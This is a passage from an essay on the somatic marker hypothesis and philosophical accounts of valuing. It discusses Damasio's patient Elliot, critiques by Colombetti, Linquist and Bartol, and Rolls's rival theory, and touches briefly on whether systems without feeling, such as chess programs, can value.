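# Somatic markers and affect in human valuation, and what they imply for AI without feeling

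## What it means to say that valuing needs feeling

Psychologists use "affect" as a general word for states with a positive or negative character, such as pleasure, dread, disgust or contentment. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people choose well partly because signals from the body, or the brain's substitutes for them, mark options as good or bad. This is nearly the reverse of an old and common view that affect disturbs good judgement. Some philosophers go further than Damasio and treat feeling as part of valuing something. If they are right, a system without feeling, including an AI system, could rank outcomes without valuing any of them.

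The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes Joseph, who is convinced that one course of action is better than another, all things considered, but freely takes the one he thinks is worse. It also describes Jimmy, who picks chocolate mousse over healthier dry cereal. Jimmy's choice isn't strange, because health is only one of several considerations. Joseph's judgement, by contrast, already took all of them into account. Does Joseph value the option he passed over?

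The moral philosopher R. M. Hare would have said that he does not. On Hare's account, to judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to accept a command addressed to oneself, and anyone who accepts the command carries it out if he can. So either Joseph could not help himself, or he was only reporting what other people would call better. J. L. Austin's example of a diner at a college high table counts against this account. The diner calmly takes two portions of an ice-cream bombe when only one is his, perhaps against his own principles. Most people will recognise this behaviour. Still, judging an option best seems more closely connected to choosing it than judging a stone the roundest is to picking it up. Judgement normally leads to choice but sometimes fails to, and affect is one possible link between them. Damasio's patient Elliot, who reasoned well after brain surgery but ran his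 life badly, looks like a lasting, clinical case of judgement failing to lead to choice.

### What "valuing" covers

Part of the difficulty over Joseph is that people use "valuing" for at least five things. The first is choosing, as a rat does when it presses a lever for food. The second is ranking consistently, as when someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also takes tea over water, and does so again the next day. The third is judging a thing good, which Joseph does. The fourth is being moved by it, which means feeling or having some pull towards it now. The fifth is caring about it over months or years.

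Philosophers disagree about which of these counts as valuing. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* lists several rival accounts, including David Lewis's, on which valuing something is desiring to desire it, and Michael Smith's, on which it is essentially judging it good. On Smith's account, Joseph values what he did not choose.

Samuel Scheffler asks for more. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out Scheffler's four conditions for valuing something for its own sake:

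- a belief that the thing is good, valuable or worthy
- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the circumstances
- a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate
- a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

Someone who values opera, then, believes that going to the opera is worthwhile, is liable to be disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, does not find that disappointment silly, and gives opera some priority when planning their week. Kubala accepts that a person can hold the belief without the rest. A person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them, because nobody has the time or emotional capacity to be invested in everything worth valuing.

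Kubala himself argues that the reverse also happens. In his example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the players, and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. He thinks his disappointment is fitting, but when asked, he still says that following football isn't a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, so emotions and motives can amount to valuing without the belief. He answers the objection that Rafael believes in football's worth without admitting it by pointing out that the only evidence for this hidden belief would be Rafael's emotions and behaviour.

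Unlike a single choice, caring over time involves emotions that change with the fortunes of the valued thing. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper discusses Elizabeth Anderson's view that parents who value their children feel proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger. A fixed score for each child would not capture this. It is therefore useful to distinguish a thin sense of valuing, which is ranking things as better or worse in a way that guides choice, from a fuller sense, which adds being moved by those things over time. On the occasion described, Joseph only ranks the options, and his ranking does not guide him. Whether he values the better option in the fuller sense depends on what else is true of him, for instance whether he regrets the choice and tries to do better next week.

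### Affect, emotion, feeling and interoception

Researchers also use the terms for affect inconsistently. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* cites a review that collected 92 definitions of emotion, along with nine statements by sceptics. Two recent papers define their terms clearly enough to work with. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, use "affect" for positive or negative states that an animal may or may not experience consciously, and "feelings" only for the conscious experience of those states. van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, define an emotion as a regulatory bodily response, triggered by an outside event, that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of the bodily changes during that response.

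On either proposal, the response can come before the feeling or without it. In an example from *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026), people jump out of the way of a car and feel afraid afterwards. *Does Neutral Affect Exist?* also distinguishes finding a situation bad (evaluative valence) from being in a state that feels bad (affective valence), where "valence" means the positive or negative direction of a state. For example, a doctor reading a stranger's scan may find the news very bad but not feel much.

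Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breath, hunger or a full stomach. In *The Mind From Within*, Monti and Aglioti (2026) distinguish interoceptive accuracy, sensibility and awareness. Researchers test accuracy by asking people to detect their own heartbeats or breaths. Sensibility is how much attention people say they pay to such signals, and awareness is how well their self-assessment matches their test result. These measures concern what people can perceive or report, but the body also sends the brain many signals that never reach consciousness. A poor score on a heartbeat test therefore does not show that the signals are absent.

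### Influence, dependence and constitution

"Valuing needs feeling" can mean three things of very different strength. The influence claim is that affect alters human valuing, which few people would dispute. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes a family of theories on which people use their current feelings as a quick source of information when they judge or decide. A person could use feelings this way and still be able to judge or decide without them.

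The dependence claim is that human valuing fails, or works badly, without affect. This is a claim about how humans happen to work, so it does not imply that anything that values must have affect, just as the dependence of human thought on a beating heart does not imply that anything that thinks must have a heart.

The constitutive claim is that affect is part of what valuing is. Drummond, a philosopher in the phenomenological tradition (which studies the structure of experience), reports that some phenomenologists think valuing a thing necessarily involves feeling or emotion. Scheffler's second and third conditions commit him to a version of this claim because they require emotional susceptibility. *Affective Scaffolds, Expressive Arts, and Cognition* starts from affect rather than valuing and comes close to the same claim, describing affective states as ways in which an individual cares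 about things. Unlike the dependence claim, the constitutive claim has consequences beyond human beings, because it implies that anything without affect does not value, however well it chooses.

If feeling is part of a certain kind of valuing, as the constitutive claim holds, then valuing of that kind depends on feeling, because removing a part of something damages or destroys it. Dependence alone does not show that feeling is part of valuing. Even perfect evidence that people without affect choose badly would leave open whether some other kind of system could value by different means.

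### Three readings of "affect"

The meaning of each claim also depends on what counts as affect. On the narrowest reading, called the conscious reading here, affect is conscious bodily feeling. Several emotion theorists define emotion as partly conscious experience. The bodily part of this reading fits the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's view, as *Affect, desire and interpretation* presents it, that affective feelings are coarse sensations of the body's inner condition, consciously experienced as more or less pleasant and more or less agitated.

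On the bodily reading, affect is a bodily signal, or the brain's simulation of one, whether or not the person consciously feels it. Someone whose heart speeds up at the sight of a bad bargain has affect in this sense even if he notices nothing. *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization* describes a similar notion, "core affect", a mental representation of bodily changes that only sometimes brings pleasure or displeasure.

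The functional reading also drops the requirement of a body and counts any internal good-or-bad state that influences choice. Paul and Mendl move toward this reading because they cannot ask a rat how it feels. They define affective states as those caused by rewards, punishers or their predictors, where a reward is anything an animal will work for. They still assume that these states occur in nervous systems, but other authors go further. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* defines valence as the single number produced by an agent's objective function, the rule by which the agent scores its situation.

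In a 2005 experiment, Winkielman and colleagues flashed happy or angry faces at people very briefly and then gave them a drink. Zhang and Winkielman report that those who saw happy faces drank more and rated the drink more highly than those who saw angry ones, yet participants denied any change in how they felt. Whether valuing the drink required affect depends on how we read that claim.

On the conscious reading, the claim is hard to defend because the participants noticed no feeling. It might still survive, since Zhang and Winkielman allow that the faces may have made the drink itself seem nicer. That would be a conscious change of a sort, though not a feeling that people could identify as their own mood. The claim is easier to defend on the bodily reading. In other studies, briefly shown faces caused changes in the heart, pupils and sweat glands, so an unfelt bodily reaction might have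 influenced the participants' choices here, and a researcher could look for one. On the functional reading, the claim can hardly fail, because whatever inside the participants favoured the drink and led them to take more of it is affect by definition.

On the functional reading, the claim that valuing needs affect excludes very little. A chess program gives each position a number and plays towards the higher numbers. It has no feelings and no body to simulate, but if the functional reading requires only a score that steers choice, the program has affect. The conscious reading would exclude a great deal, but it is also the hardest to support.

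### The parts of the brain and body involved

Most of the evidence concerns a few brain structures. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. The orbitofrontal cortex is the underside of the frontal lobes. The two overlap, and research teams draw the border in different places, so they may classify the same patient differently.

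The amygdala is a small cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe. It responds to threats and fearful faces, among other things. When Inman and colleagues stimulated it electrically in human patients, they saw changes such as a faster heartbeat and higher skin conductance, but Zhang and Winkielman note that only one of the eight people who showed such changes reported fear. The insula is a region of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, and it receives many of the signals from the internal organs. Signals from the airways, for example, travel up the vagus nerve to the brainstem, as Monti and Aglioti describe, and from there to the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) and the insula.

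Signals in the other direction travel through the autonomic nervous system, the network of nerves that adjusts heart rate, digestion, blood vessels and sweating without deliberate control. Sweating is convenient to measure. Researchers place two electrodes on the fingers or palm and pass a tiny current between them. When something arouses the person, autonomic nerves activate the sweat glands, and the skin's conductance rises within a few seconds and then falls back. This brief rise, called a skin conductance response, measures only arousal. A hoped-for win and a dreaded loss can produce the same rise, and researchers cannot tell from it whether the person felt anything.

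### What evidence could settle each claim

Correlations support the influence claim at most. Monti and Aglioti describe a study in which people chose the film they preferred from pairs of popular titles. The vmPFC responded more strongly to each heartbeat during these choices than when the same people judged which title had the higher visual contrast. The strength of the link between heartbeat responses and vmPFC activity during choice also predicted how consistent the choices were. These results fit the idea that bodily signals help people rank things, but a third factor, such as attention, could have both strengthened the link and made the choices more consistent.

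Experiments that change affect and then measure choice give stronger evidence. Srivastava and colleagues used a task to make people angry, then offered them either $5 or $1 out of $10. According to Zhang and Winkielman, people rejected fewer offers if the researchers had first warned them that their anger came from the task. The anger seems to have altered their choices, because people could set it aside once they knew its source. But the experiment didn't test whether people need affect to choose, since nobody in it had to choose without affect.

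To show that valuing depends on affect, researchers need cases in which affect is missing, and brain damage provides some of them. *Methods matter*, a primer on the subject, describes the usual approach, which is to find a region whose activity accompanies a behaviour, then interfere with the region and see whether the behaviour changes. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* says that studying lesions (areas of damage) can show that a region is necessary, which brain imaging alone cannot do. Other papers are rightly more cautious. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* notes that lasting impairments tend to follow very large lesions, which make it hard to tell which damaged part mattered. It also asks whether a region was ever "necessary" if the patient recovers when surviving circuits adapt. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain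 Region* adds that experimenters do not assign the damage, so some of the problems seen after an injury may be due to problems that existed before it.

Suppose a patient with vmPFC damage chooses badly and no longer shows skin conductance responses before risky choices. If "feeling" means a bodily response, this supports the claim that valuing depends on feeling, unless the lesion also damaged something else that good choice requires, such as the ability to compare options or to switch away from one that is no longer profitable. The lost bodily response would then be another effect of the lesion, not the cause of the bad choices.

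Dissociations help to separate these possibilities. In a dissociation, damage impairs one function and spares another; a double dissociation adds damage elsewhere with the opposite pattern. If people who lose their bodily signals through an injury outside the frontal lobes still choose well, it is doubtful that good choices depend on those signals. If they choose badly, as people with frontal damage do, the case for dependence is much stronger, because the two groups do not share a brain lesion that could explain both results.

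The constitutive claim is in one way easier to test, since a single clear case of valuing without affect would refute it on the reading in question. Scheffler holds that valuing requires a susceptibility to emotion, which a person keeps while asleep or filling in a tax return, so one unemotional choice is not a counterexample to his view. A counterexample would be someone who lacked the susceptibility altogether and still valued things.

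The other danger is that a defender may refuse to call the case valuing. A similar dispute has arisen over moral belief. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, argues that such patients answer moral questions as other people do but are not moved by their answers, so moral judgement can exist without motivation. Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may not hold the beliefs and may only be reasoning hypothetically. Roskies answers that hypothetical reasoning could not lead a patient to the ordinary answer to "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", because the patient has to accept a moral premise at some point. She adds that denying the belief only because the motivation is missing assumes what is in dispute. Her description of the patients is contested, but her objection to this form of argument holds, and it applies equally to valuing. Anyone who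 wants to test the constitutive claim against evidence has to say which sense of "valuing" and which reading of "affect" they mean before they look at the case.

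## The somatic marker hypothesis and its rivals

The somatic marker hypothesis claims that valuation depends on affect, understood as bodily response, mainly in personal and social choices. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) briefly explains how the markers are supposed to work. Critics have since complained that the hypothesis is too loose to test, or that it is several hypotheses. Others think the brain can judge what is good or bad without involving the body.

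### James and Lange

The bodily view goes back to the 1880s, when the psychologist William James and the physician Carl Lange separately proposed that people feel an emotion because they sense changes in their own bodies. On this view, a man who meets a threat runs, his heart pounds, and he feels afraid because he senses the running and the pounding. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Rolls (2025) objects that this doesn't explain why some events make people run and others don't. He also thinks the bodily changes are too similar to produce the whole variety of emotions, since measurements of heart rate, breathing, sweating and hormones can roughly separate anger from fear but not much more. Injected adrenaline can make an emotion stronger, but whether people become angry or happy depends on their situation. Damasio, unlike James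 and Lange, wants to explain choice rather than emotional feeling. His answer to the first objection is that past experience largely determines which situations produce which bodily states.

### How a marker works

Damasio started from patients with vmPFC damage who made ruinous choices about work, money and friends, although their intelligence, memory, language and attention tested normal. They also showed and felt less emotion than their situations called for. He could find no other impairment to explain their choices, so he inferred that the loss of emotion played an important part in them.

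To illustrate his mechanism, suppose Nina is looking for a flatmate. Two years ago she took in a charming man who was vague about money, and she spent the winter dreading the post because of his unpaid bills. Four people have answered her advertisement. One is also charming, and he laughs when she asks about the deposit.

On Damasio's account, during that bad winter Nina's vmPFC recorded a link between a kind of situation (a charming flatmate who is vague about money) and the bodily state that went with it (a tight stomach and a fast heartbeat). Other parts of the brain store the facts. The vmPFC keeps only the link, as a readiness to produce the bodily state again, so nothing has to store the state itself.

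When the applicant laughs, Nina remembers the bills and pictures herself living with him. At almost the same moment, the link in her vmPFC activates structures that produce emotional responses, such as the amygdala. The old state can then return in one of two ways. In the body loop, her stomach tightens, and signals about the change travel to the somatosensory cortices. These regions represent the state of the body, and Damasio includes the insula among them. In the as-if body loop, the brain signals these regions directly, and they take on the pattern that a tight stomach would have produced, even though her stomach hasn't changed.

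The pattern occurs together with the picture of living with this man, and the pairing marks that future as bad. If Nina notices the state, it works as an alarm. A pleasant state would work as an incentive. If she doesn't notice it, it can still bias her, so that she cools towards the applicant without knowing why. Damasio suggests that this unnoticed influence may work through chemical messengers such as dopamine, which act on wide areas of the brain. He also thinks markers strengthen attention and working memory, which would help Nina keep the deposit in mind while the applicant talks about something else.

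Nina therefore drops him before comparing the other three on rent, working hours and tidiness. The marker reduces the number of applicants she has to reason about, but it doesn't replace her reasoning. Without markers, all four applicants would look roughly equal, and she would have to think through the possible consequences of choosing each. Damasio expects people without markers to choose slowly and make mistakes, or to choose randomly or on impulse.

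Damasio argues that the body is involved in decisions like choosing a flatmate because social life brings rewards and punishments, and with them pain, pleasure and changes in how the body regulates itself. A system that evolved to steer animals away from immediate danger could have come to guide more abstract choices as well. This history is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the body still guides such choices.

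Damasio's laboratory tested one prediction of the mechanism. A sudden noise should produce a bodily response through a simpler network that does not need the vmPFC, while a complicated social scene should need it. Patients with vmPFC damage on both sides had normal skin conductance responses to loud noises and deep breaths. Unlike healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere, they did not respond to pictures of social catastrophes or mutilated bodies. This supports the idea that the vmPFC connects complex situations with bodily responses. But nobody in the experiment had to choose anything, so it can't show that choices depend on the responses. The philosophers Linquist and Bartol also point out in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* that the patients responded normally when they described the pictures aloud, so the content of a picture could still produce a bodily response when they put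 it into words.

### Unfelt markers and the problem of testing

A person may be unaware of a marker. Damasio accepts that people make many daily decisions without feelings, but says that the bodily state, or its simulation, may still have occurred without their attending to it. If Nina says that she felt nothing when she turned the applicant down, that is not evidence against his hypothesis. Because a marker can influence a decision without being felt, the hypothesis also gives little support to the conscious reading of the dependence claim.

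The as-if loop makes testing harder still. Damasio believes the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's development, but that adults may use the as-if loop more often. In a discussion printed with the 1996 paper, the Cambridge psychologist B. J. Everitt asked him whether experimentally changing people's bodily responses would change how they gambled. Damasio replied that in most circumstances the brain bypasses the body entirely, so changes in the body should have relatively little effect on decisions. He expected the body to matter more during development and in unusual situations. He also said evidence from people with damaged spinal cords or peripheral nerves suggested some effect, and that the question needed more study.

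This reply protects the hypothesis from the obvious test, which is whether people who have lost bodily feedback still choose well. If they do, a defender can say that the as-if loop has taken over, so the result would count against the body loop but not against the hypothesis as a whole. People who had lacked bodily feedback from birth would be a harder case for Damasio, since he thinks real bodily states play a large part during development.

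The hypothesis can still be tested, because both loops end in the somatosensory cortices. If either loop is necessary for choices like Nina's, damage to those regions should impair them even when the vmPFC is intact. Rolls draws much the same prediction from the hypothesis, but he thinks it very unlikely that people need the somatosensory cortex to have an emotional response to something they see, or to act on it. However, he also notes that patients with more damage to the somatosensory cortex reported a greater loss of emotion, which counts against his view. He suggests that this damage, which was often in or near the insula, might have interrupted connections of the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. That is possible, and in any case the finding concerns the emotions that patients reported, not the quality of their choices.

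A defender could also appeal to a separate covert mechanism that Damasio lists, in which an emotional response triggers the release of dopamine or a similar chemical, which then biases thinking. This mechanism may not require the somatosensory cortices. If it counts as a somatic marker, then a patient with no bodily feedback and badly damaged somatosensory cortices could still have markers. The word "somatic" would then add very little, and the affect in the hypothesis would be little more than affect on the functional reading. Anyone who wants to defend the hypothesis as a claim about the body should therefore leave this mechanism out.

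### One hypothesis or many?

Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, traces much of the confusion about the hypothesis to the way Damasio and his colleagues described Elliot. In some accounts he can't make up his mind and spends hours comparing restaurants. In others he decides too readily, as when he ignored his relatives' warnings and put all his money into a partnership with a man of doubtful reputation. Colombetti argues that these descriptions have led to two different hypotheses.

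She calls the general one SMH-G. It holds that somatic states embody people's preferences and that people need these states to choose at all. If it is true, a person without markers should procrastinate, get lost in reasoning and do very little. Without her markers, Nina would never settle on a flatmate. The specific one, SMH-S, holds that somatic states make people take account of the long-term outcomes of their options. If it is true, a person without markers should act readily but for immediate benefits, so Nina would take the charming man because he can move in on Friday. Either hypothesis could be true without the other, and Damasio's prediction that choices will be slow, or else random and impulsive, covers both outcomes.

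Colombetti argues that the evidence supports neither version of the hypothesis. The Iowa Gambling Task, the experiment that Damasio's group relied on most, cannot test SMH-S, because players who cared only about the next card could learn to prefer the same decks as players who cared about the long run. She suggests tasks in which people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A rise in healthy people's skin conductance before they chose the later reward, but not before they chose the earlier one, would support SMH-S. This would be a better test than the card game, although the result would still be only a correlation.

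As for SMH-G, patients with vmPFC damage choose fairly consistently in the gambling task, so they don't seem to lack preferences altogether. A defender can reply that the patients have some other marker. Colombetti's main complaint is that this reply is always available. If skin conductance doesn't change, heart rate might, or blood pressure, pupil size, hormones, muscle tension or the position of the joints. If none of these changes, the brain might be simulating one of them. She concludes that SMH-G is virtually impossible to disprove. This is a little too strong if every marker requires the somatosensory cortices, because damage to them would then provide a test. But she is right about experiments that measure only one or two bodily responses, as most do. She proposes specifying the signal and the part of deciding that requires it, for example by distinguishing having a preference from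 having the drive to act on it.

Linquist and Bartol take this further by dividing a decision into five stages. In Nina's case they would be:

- noticing that she has a decision to make, when the applicant laughs about the deposit
- thinking of options, such as refusing him, accepting him or asking for the money first
- deliberating, which means finding the considerations that are relevant and also knowing when to stop
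- evaluating, which means giving each option or consideration a value and then ranking the options
- acting, for instance by actually sending him a refusal.

Deliberating and evaluating each involve two jobs, so there are six jobs for markers to do before the final stage. In each job, markers might improve speed, accuracy or both, and they might be necessary or merely helpful. This gives 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible hypotheses. In the final stage, markers could only supply motivation, but again they might be necessary or merely helpful, which brings the total to 38. Many of these hypotheses are compatible, because markers could do several jobs at once, but their number is still a problem for anyone who claims that an experiment supports "the" somatic marker hypothesis.

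Damasio mostly places markers in the middle of decision-making, where people think of options, deliberate and evaluate. Linquist and Bartol think the evidence points to the beginning and end, where people notice that there is something to decide and move to act. They rely mainly on tests that Damasio and Jeffrey Saver gave Elliot and published in 1991. Elliot thought of more solutions to social problems than the comparison group did, and he listed more consequences when he had to imagine, for example, that a bank had overpaid him. He was better than normal at planning the steps towards a social goal, and his moral reasoning was normal. In each test the experimenter presented him with the problem, and he didn't have to carry out his answer. At home he had to notice problems himself and act on them, and an early report by Damasio and Paul Eslinger describes him as not spontaneously motivated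 for action.

Linquist and Bartol give an example of how a marker would work at the first stage. A child runs into the road after a ball, and her mother scolds her. The next time the ball rolls away, the sight of the road sets off a bodily response that interrupts the game and makes her think about crossing safely.

One weakness of their argument, which they acknowledge, is that it rests largely on one patient. Another is that the tests are least informative about evaluation, because most required Elliot to produce ideas and only the moral interview required a verdict. A person could answer questions about other people's dilemmas by applying learned rules, without preferring anything. Saver and Damasio wrote that Elliot was reluctant to choose in the moral interview and needed prompting. According to the earlier report, however, he answered such questions without hesitation.

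The hours Elliot spent choosing restaurants are also a problem for Linquist and Bartol, since they look like a failure to stop deliberating or to rank. Linquist and Bartol suggest that his sense of when to decide was unreliable, sometimes failing to signal and sometimes signalling too often. A mechanism that can err in both directions fits indecision and impulsiveness equally well, so this suggestion has the same fault as the hypotheses they criticise. They also suggest that Elliot did choose a restaurant but lacked the motivation to go in, and so started again. This is better because someone could have tested it by asking him in the car park which restaurant was best. Eslinger and Damasio wrote that he could not decide even after driving to each one, which counts against this suggestion, although they had no measure that would separate deciding from acting.

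If Linquist and Bartol are right, people without markers can still rank things, but they may not notice when a ranking matters or be moved to act on it. Valuing in the thin sense would then depend on markers much less than valuing in the fuller sense.

### Rolls's alternative

Rolls links emotion closely to choice but gives the body no role in that link. His definitions of reward and emotion resemble Paul and Mendl's, but he applies them to humans as well as other animals. He defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive. The sound of a bus approaching fast produces fear, and escape from danger produces relief. Losing an expected reward produces anger or frustration if the person can do something about it, and sadness if not.

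On this theory the brain learns what to do in two stages. First, the orbitofrontal cortex learns which sights and sounds predict which rewards, and it represents how much reward to expect. Then the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, learns which action will obtain the reward. Rolls gives a simple calculation. If a drink of fruit juice is worth 1 and arrives half the time, its expected value is

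0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Before the outcome, the person or animal is in a motivational state with a value of 0.5. Afterwards, the emotional state has a value of 1 if the juice comes and 0 if it doesn't.

Rolls counts only some useful responses as emotional. If an animal has eaten its fill of a food and immediately stops working for it, its behaviour depended on the food's value. If it keeps responding, the behaviour has become a habit, and he thinks habits involve little emotion. Reflexes and simple conditioned responses, such as salivating at the sound of a bell, don't need an emotional state either. He proposes that genes specify perhaps a hundred basic rewards and punishers, such as sweet tastes and pain, and that animals can learn whatever actions obtain or avoid them.

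On this theory, Nina's orbitofrontal cortex has learned that charming people who are vague about money lead to trouble, so it gives the applicant a low value. Her vmPFC compares him with the others, and she turns him down. Her stomach may also tighten, because the same brain regions can prepare the body for action, but she doesn't have to sense or simulate the tightening to choose.

Rolls argues that the body loop would be inefficient. Nina's brain must already have worked out that the applicant is a bad prospect in order to produce dread and not delight, so it gains little by sending a signal to her stomach and then trying to measure the result. This is a good objection to the body loop as a way of finding out what is good or bad. One possible answer is that the body adds up the effects of many different rewards and punishers, and the brain reads off the total. Rolls attributes this idea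 to Damasio, but Rolls thinks the brain can already compare different rewards on a common scale. His objection is weaker against the as-if loop, which doesn't involve the stomach. Evolution also doesn't always find the most efficient design.

He also cites patients whose autonomic nerves have degenerated but who perform normally on the gambling task. He admits that Damasio could appeal to feedback from the muscles or to simulation in the brain. According to Rolls, Damasio described a weaker version of the hypothesis in a lecture in 2000, in which markers reflect only how intense an emotion is, not whether it is positive or negative. Such a marker could spur Nina to act but couldn't guide her towards one applicant over another. It would fit Linquist and Bartol's final stage much better than the 1996 mechanism would.

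If Rolls is right, valuing and affect are very closely connected, but largely because of how he defines the terms. On his definitions, anything a person works for is a reward, and rewards produce emotional states, so anyone who pursues goals, and isn't just acting out of habit, has affect in the functional sense. Bodily feeling, however, is no longer necessary. He thinks the emotional states that guide action toward goals need not be conscious. He suggests that they become feelings when they are processed by a further system that can think about its own plans and correct them, though he calls this only a plausibility argument.

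One part of the theory makes the link between valuing and affect less certain. Rolls thinks that humans can also act on reasoning, which can override the goals set by their genes. A person might decide not to have children, for example, to devote herself to science or music. If science counts as a reward simply because she works for it, then by definition it produces emotional states in her, and her valuing still involves affect. But if reasoning can set goals that are not rewards, she could value science without affect even on the functional reading. Rolls doesn't clearly settle this, though he does propose that the goals set by genes feel pleasant or unpleasant to the reasoning system, so that its choices don't stray too far from those goals.

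Rolls and Damasio agree that emotion can guide a choice when there are too many factors to reason about. They also expect people to choose badly after damage to the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, so bad choices in these patients don't show which theory is right. Damasio thinks the damage destroys the link between a situation and a bodily state, and that choices suffer because the state is missing, whereas Rolls thinks it disrupts the representation of value itself. Their predictions differ for people whose somatosensory cortices are damaged but whose orbitofrontal cortex and its connections are intact. Damasio's two loops imply that these people should have trouble with choices like Nina's, while Rolls's theory implies that they should not.

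## Single patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Damasio and Rolls both have to explain why patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage make bad choices. The patient who most shaped Damasio's view was Elliot, called EVR in the medical papers.

### Elliot

Elliot had a wife, children and a good job in a business firm when he began to have headaches and trouble concentrating. He had a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange above his nasal cavities and was pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Abel, Manzel and colleagues (2015) note in *The cognitive and behavioral effects of meningioma lesions involving ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that tumours in this area frequently change people's personality and behaviour.

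In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio reports that Elliot now needed prompting to get up and go to work. When sorting a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance to the case. His employer dismissed him, and so did later employers. He collected junk, lost his savings in a business venture, divorced, remarried against the advice of his family and friends, and divorced again. Several professionals had found his mind intact, so he looked lazy or dishonest, and the authorities refused him disability benefits. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio reported that his behaviour had stayed the same for eight years.

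Elliot scored in the superior range on intelligence tests. Damasio still expected him to fail the few tests that people with frontal damage usually fail. But Elliot had no trouble with one of these, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. He was also good at estimates that require combining scattered facts, such as the number of giraffes in New York City, and his results on a standard personality test were normal.

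The card-sorting result counts against one rival explanation, that Elliot couldn't switch away from something that had stopped working. But the test is short, and the examiner tells the person after each card whether they sorted it correctly. Elliot didn't get such frequent feedback at his office.

### What Elliot still knew

Eslinger and Damasio tested whether Elliot had forgotten how people are supposed to behave. They asked him what he would do in various situations, such as whether he would steal if he needed cash and was almost certain not to be caught. He answered much as the laboratory staff would have.

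Saver's five tests, on which Linquist and Bartol base much of their argument, support the same conclusion. Besides thinking of solutions and consequences, Elliot had to look at cartoons of social situations and pick the most likely outcome from three further pictures. He did this as well as healthy people. In the moral interview, he had to decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and justify his answer. The score depends on the kind of justification, from fear of punishment at stage 1 to social contracts and individual rights at stage 5. Elliot scored between stages 4 and 5. Damasio cites research suggesting that only about 11% of middle-class American men reason at the highest level by the age of 36.

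These results make it unlikely that Elliot had forgotten the rules, but they don't show that patients like him keep every kind of social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), a study of 20 patients, found that they had difficulty reading emotion from nonverbal signs. Someone may know that customers resent being overcharged but not see the resentment on a customer's face. Most of Saver's tests were verbal and would not have detected this problem.

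Damasio adds that in ordinary life every choice provokes a reaction from someone else, which calls for another choice. In the tests, the situation went no further once Elliot answered. After one session in which he listed many workable options, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

### Reduced feeling and weak bodily responses

Damasio admits that he overlooked Elliot's emotions at first, because Elliot was pleasant, calm and quietly funny, and many successful people are reserved. But Elliot described the collapse of his life without any sign of distress, and Damasio came to believe that he suffered more from hearing the story than Elliot did from telling it. Relatives confirmed that Elliot had become much less emotional. He occasionally lost his temper, but the anger passed almost at once.

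Elliot noticed the change when Daniel Tranel, a colleague of Damasio's, showed him pictures of burning houses, collapsing buildings and injured people. He said that topics that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer produced any reaction, good or bad. His report is evidence about affect in the sense of conscious feeling.

The main evidence for the bodily reading is that patients with vmPFC damage had weak skin conductance responses to emotional pictures. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio argued in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically* (1990) that without such responses, people lose an automatic warning against choices that bring immediate reward but later harm.

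In their review *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) report that vmPFC damage altered both patients' bodily responses to emotional material and the emotion they said they felt. Because the two changes occur together, we cannot tell from these patients whether their choices suffer from the missing feeling or the missing bodily response.

Damasio's laboratory called the condition "acquired sociopathy" because it resembles a milder form of sociopathy, a lasting disregard for others. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) trace the idea to Blumer and Benson, who called similar patients "pseudopsychopathic" in 1975. Neither term fits Elliot well, since he was polite and mostly harmed himself. "Acquired sociopathy" fits J.S. better. *Impaired social response reversal. A case of 'acquired sociopathy'* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) describes him as highly aggressive and callous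 after an injury to his right frontal lobe. A third man, a New York stockbroker whom the neurologist Brickner studied in 1932, was boastful and sometimes cruel to his wife. He kept planning his return to work but never carried out even the simplest of the plans. All three men behaved badly or unwisely after frontal damage, but giving them the same label is not evidence that the same mechanism had failed in each.

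### Phineas Gage

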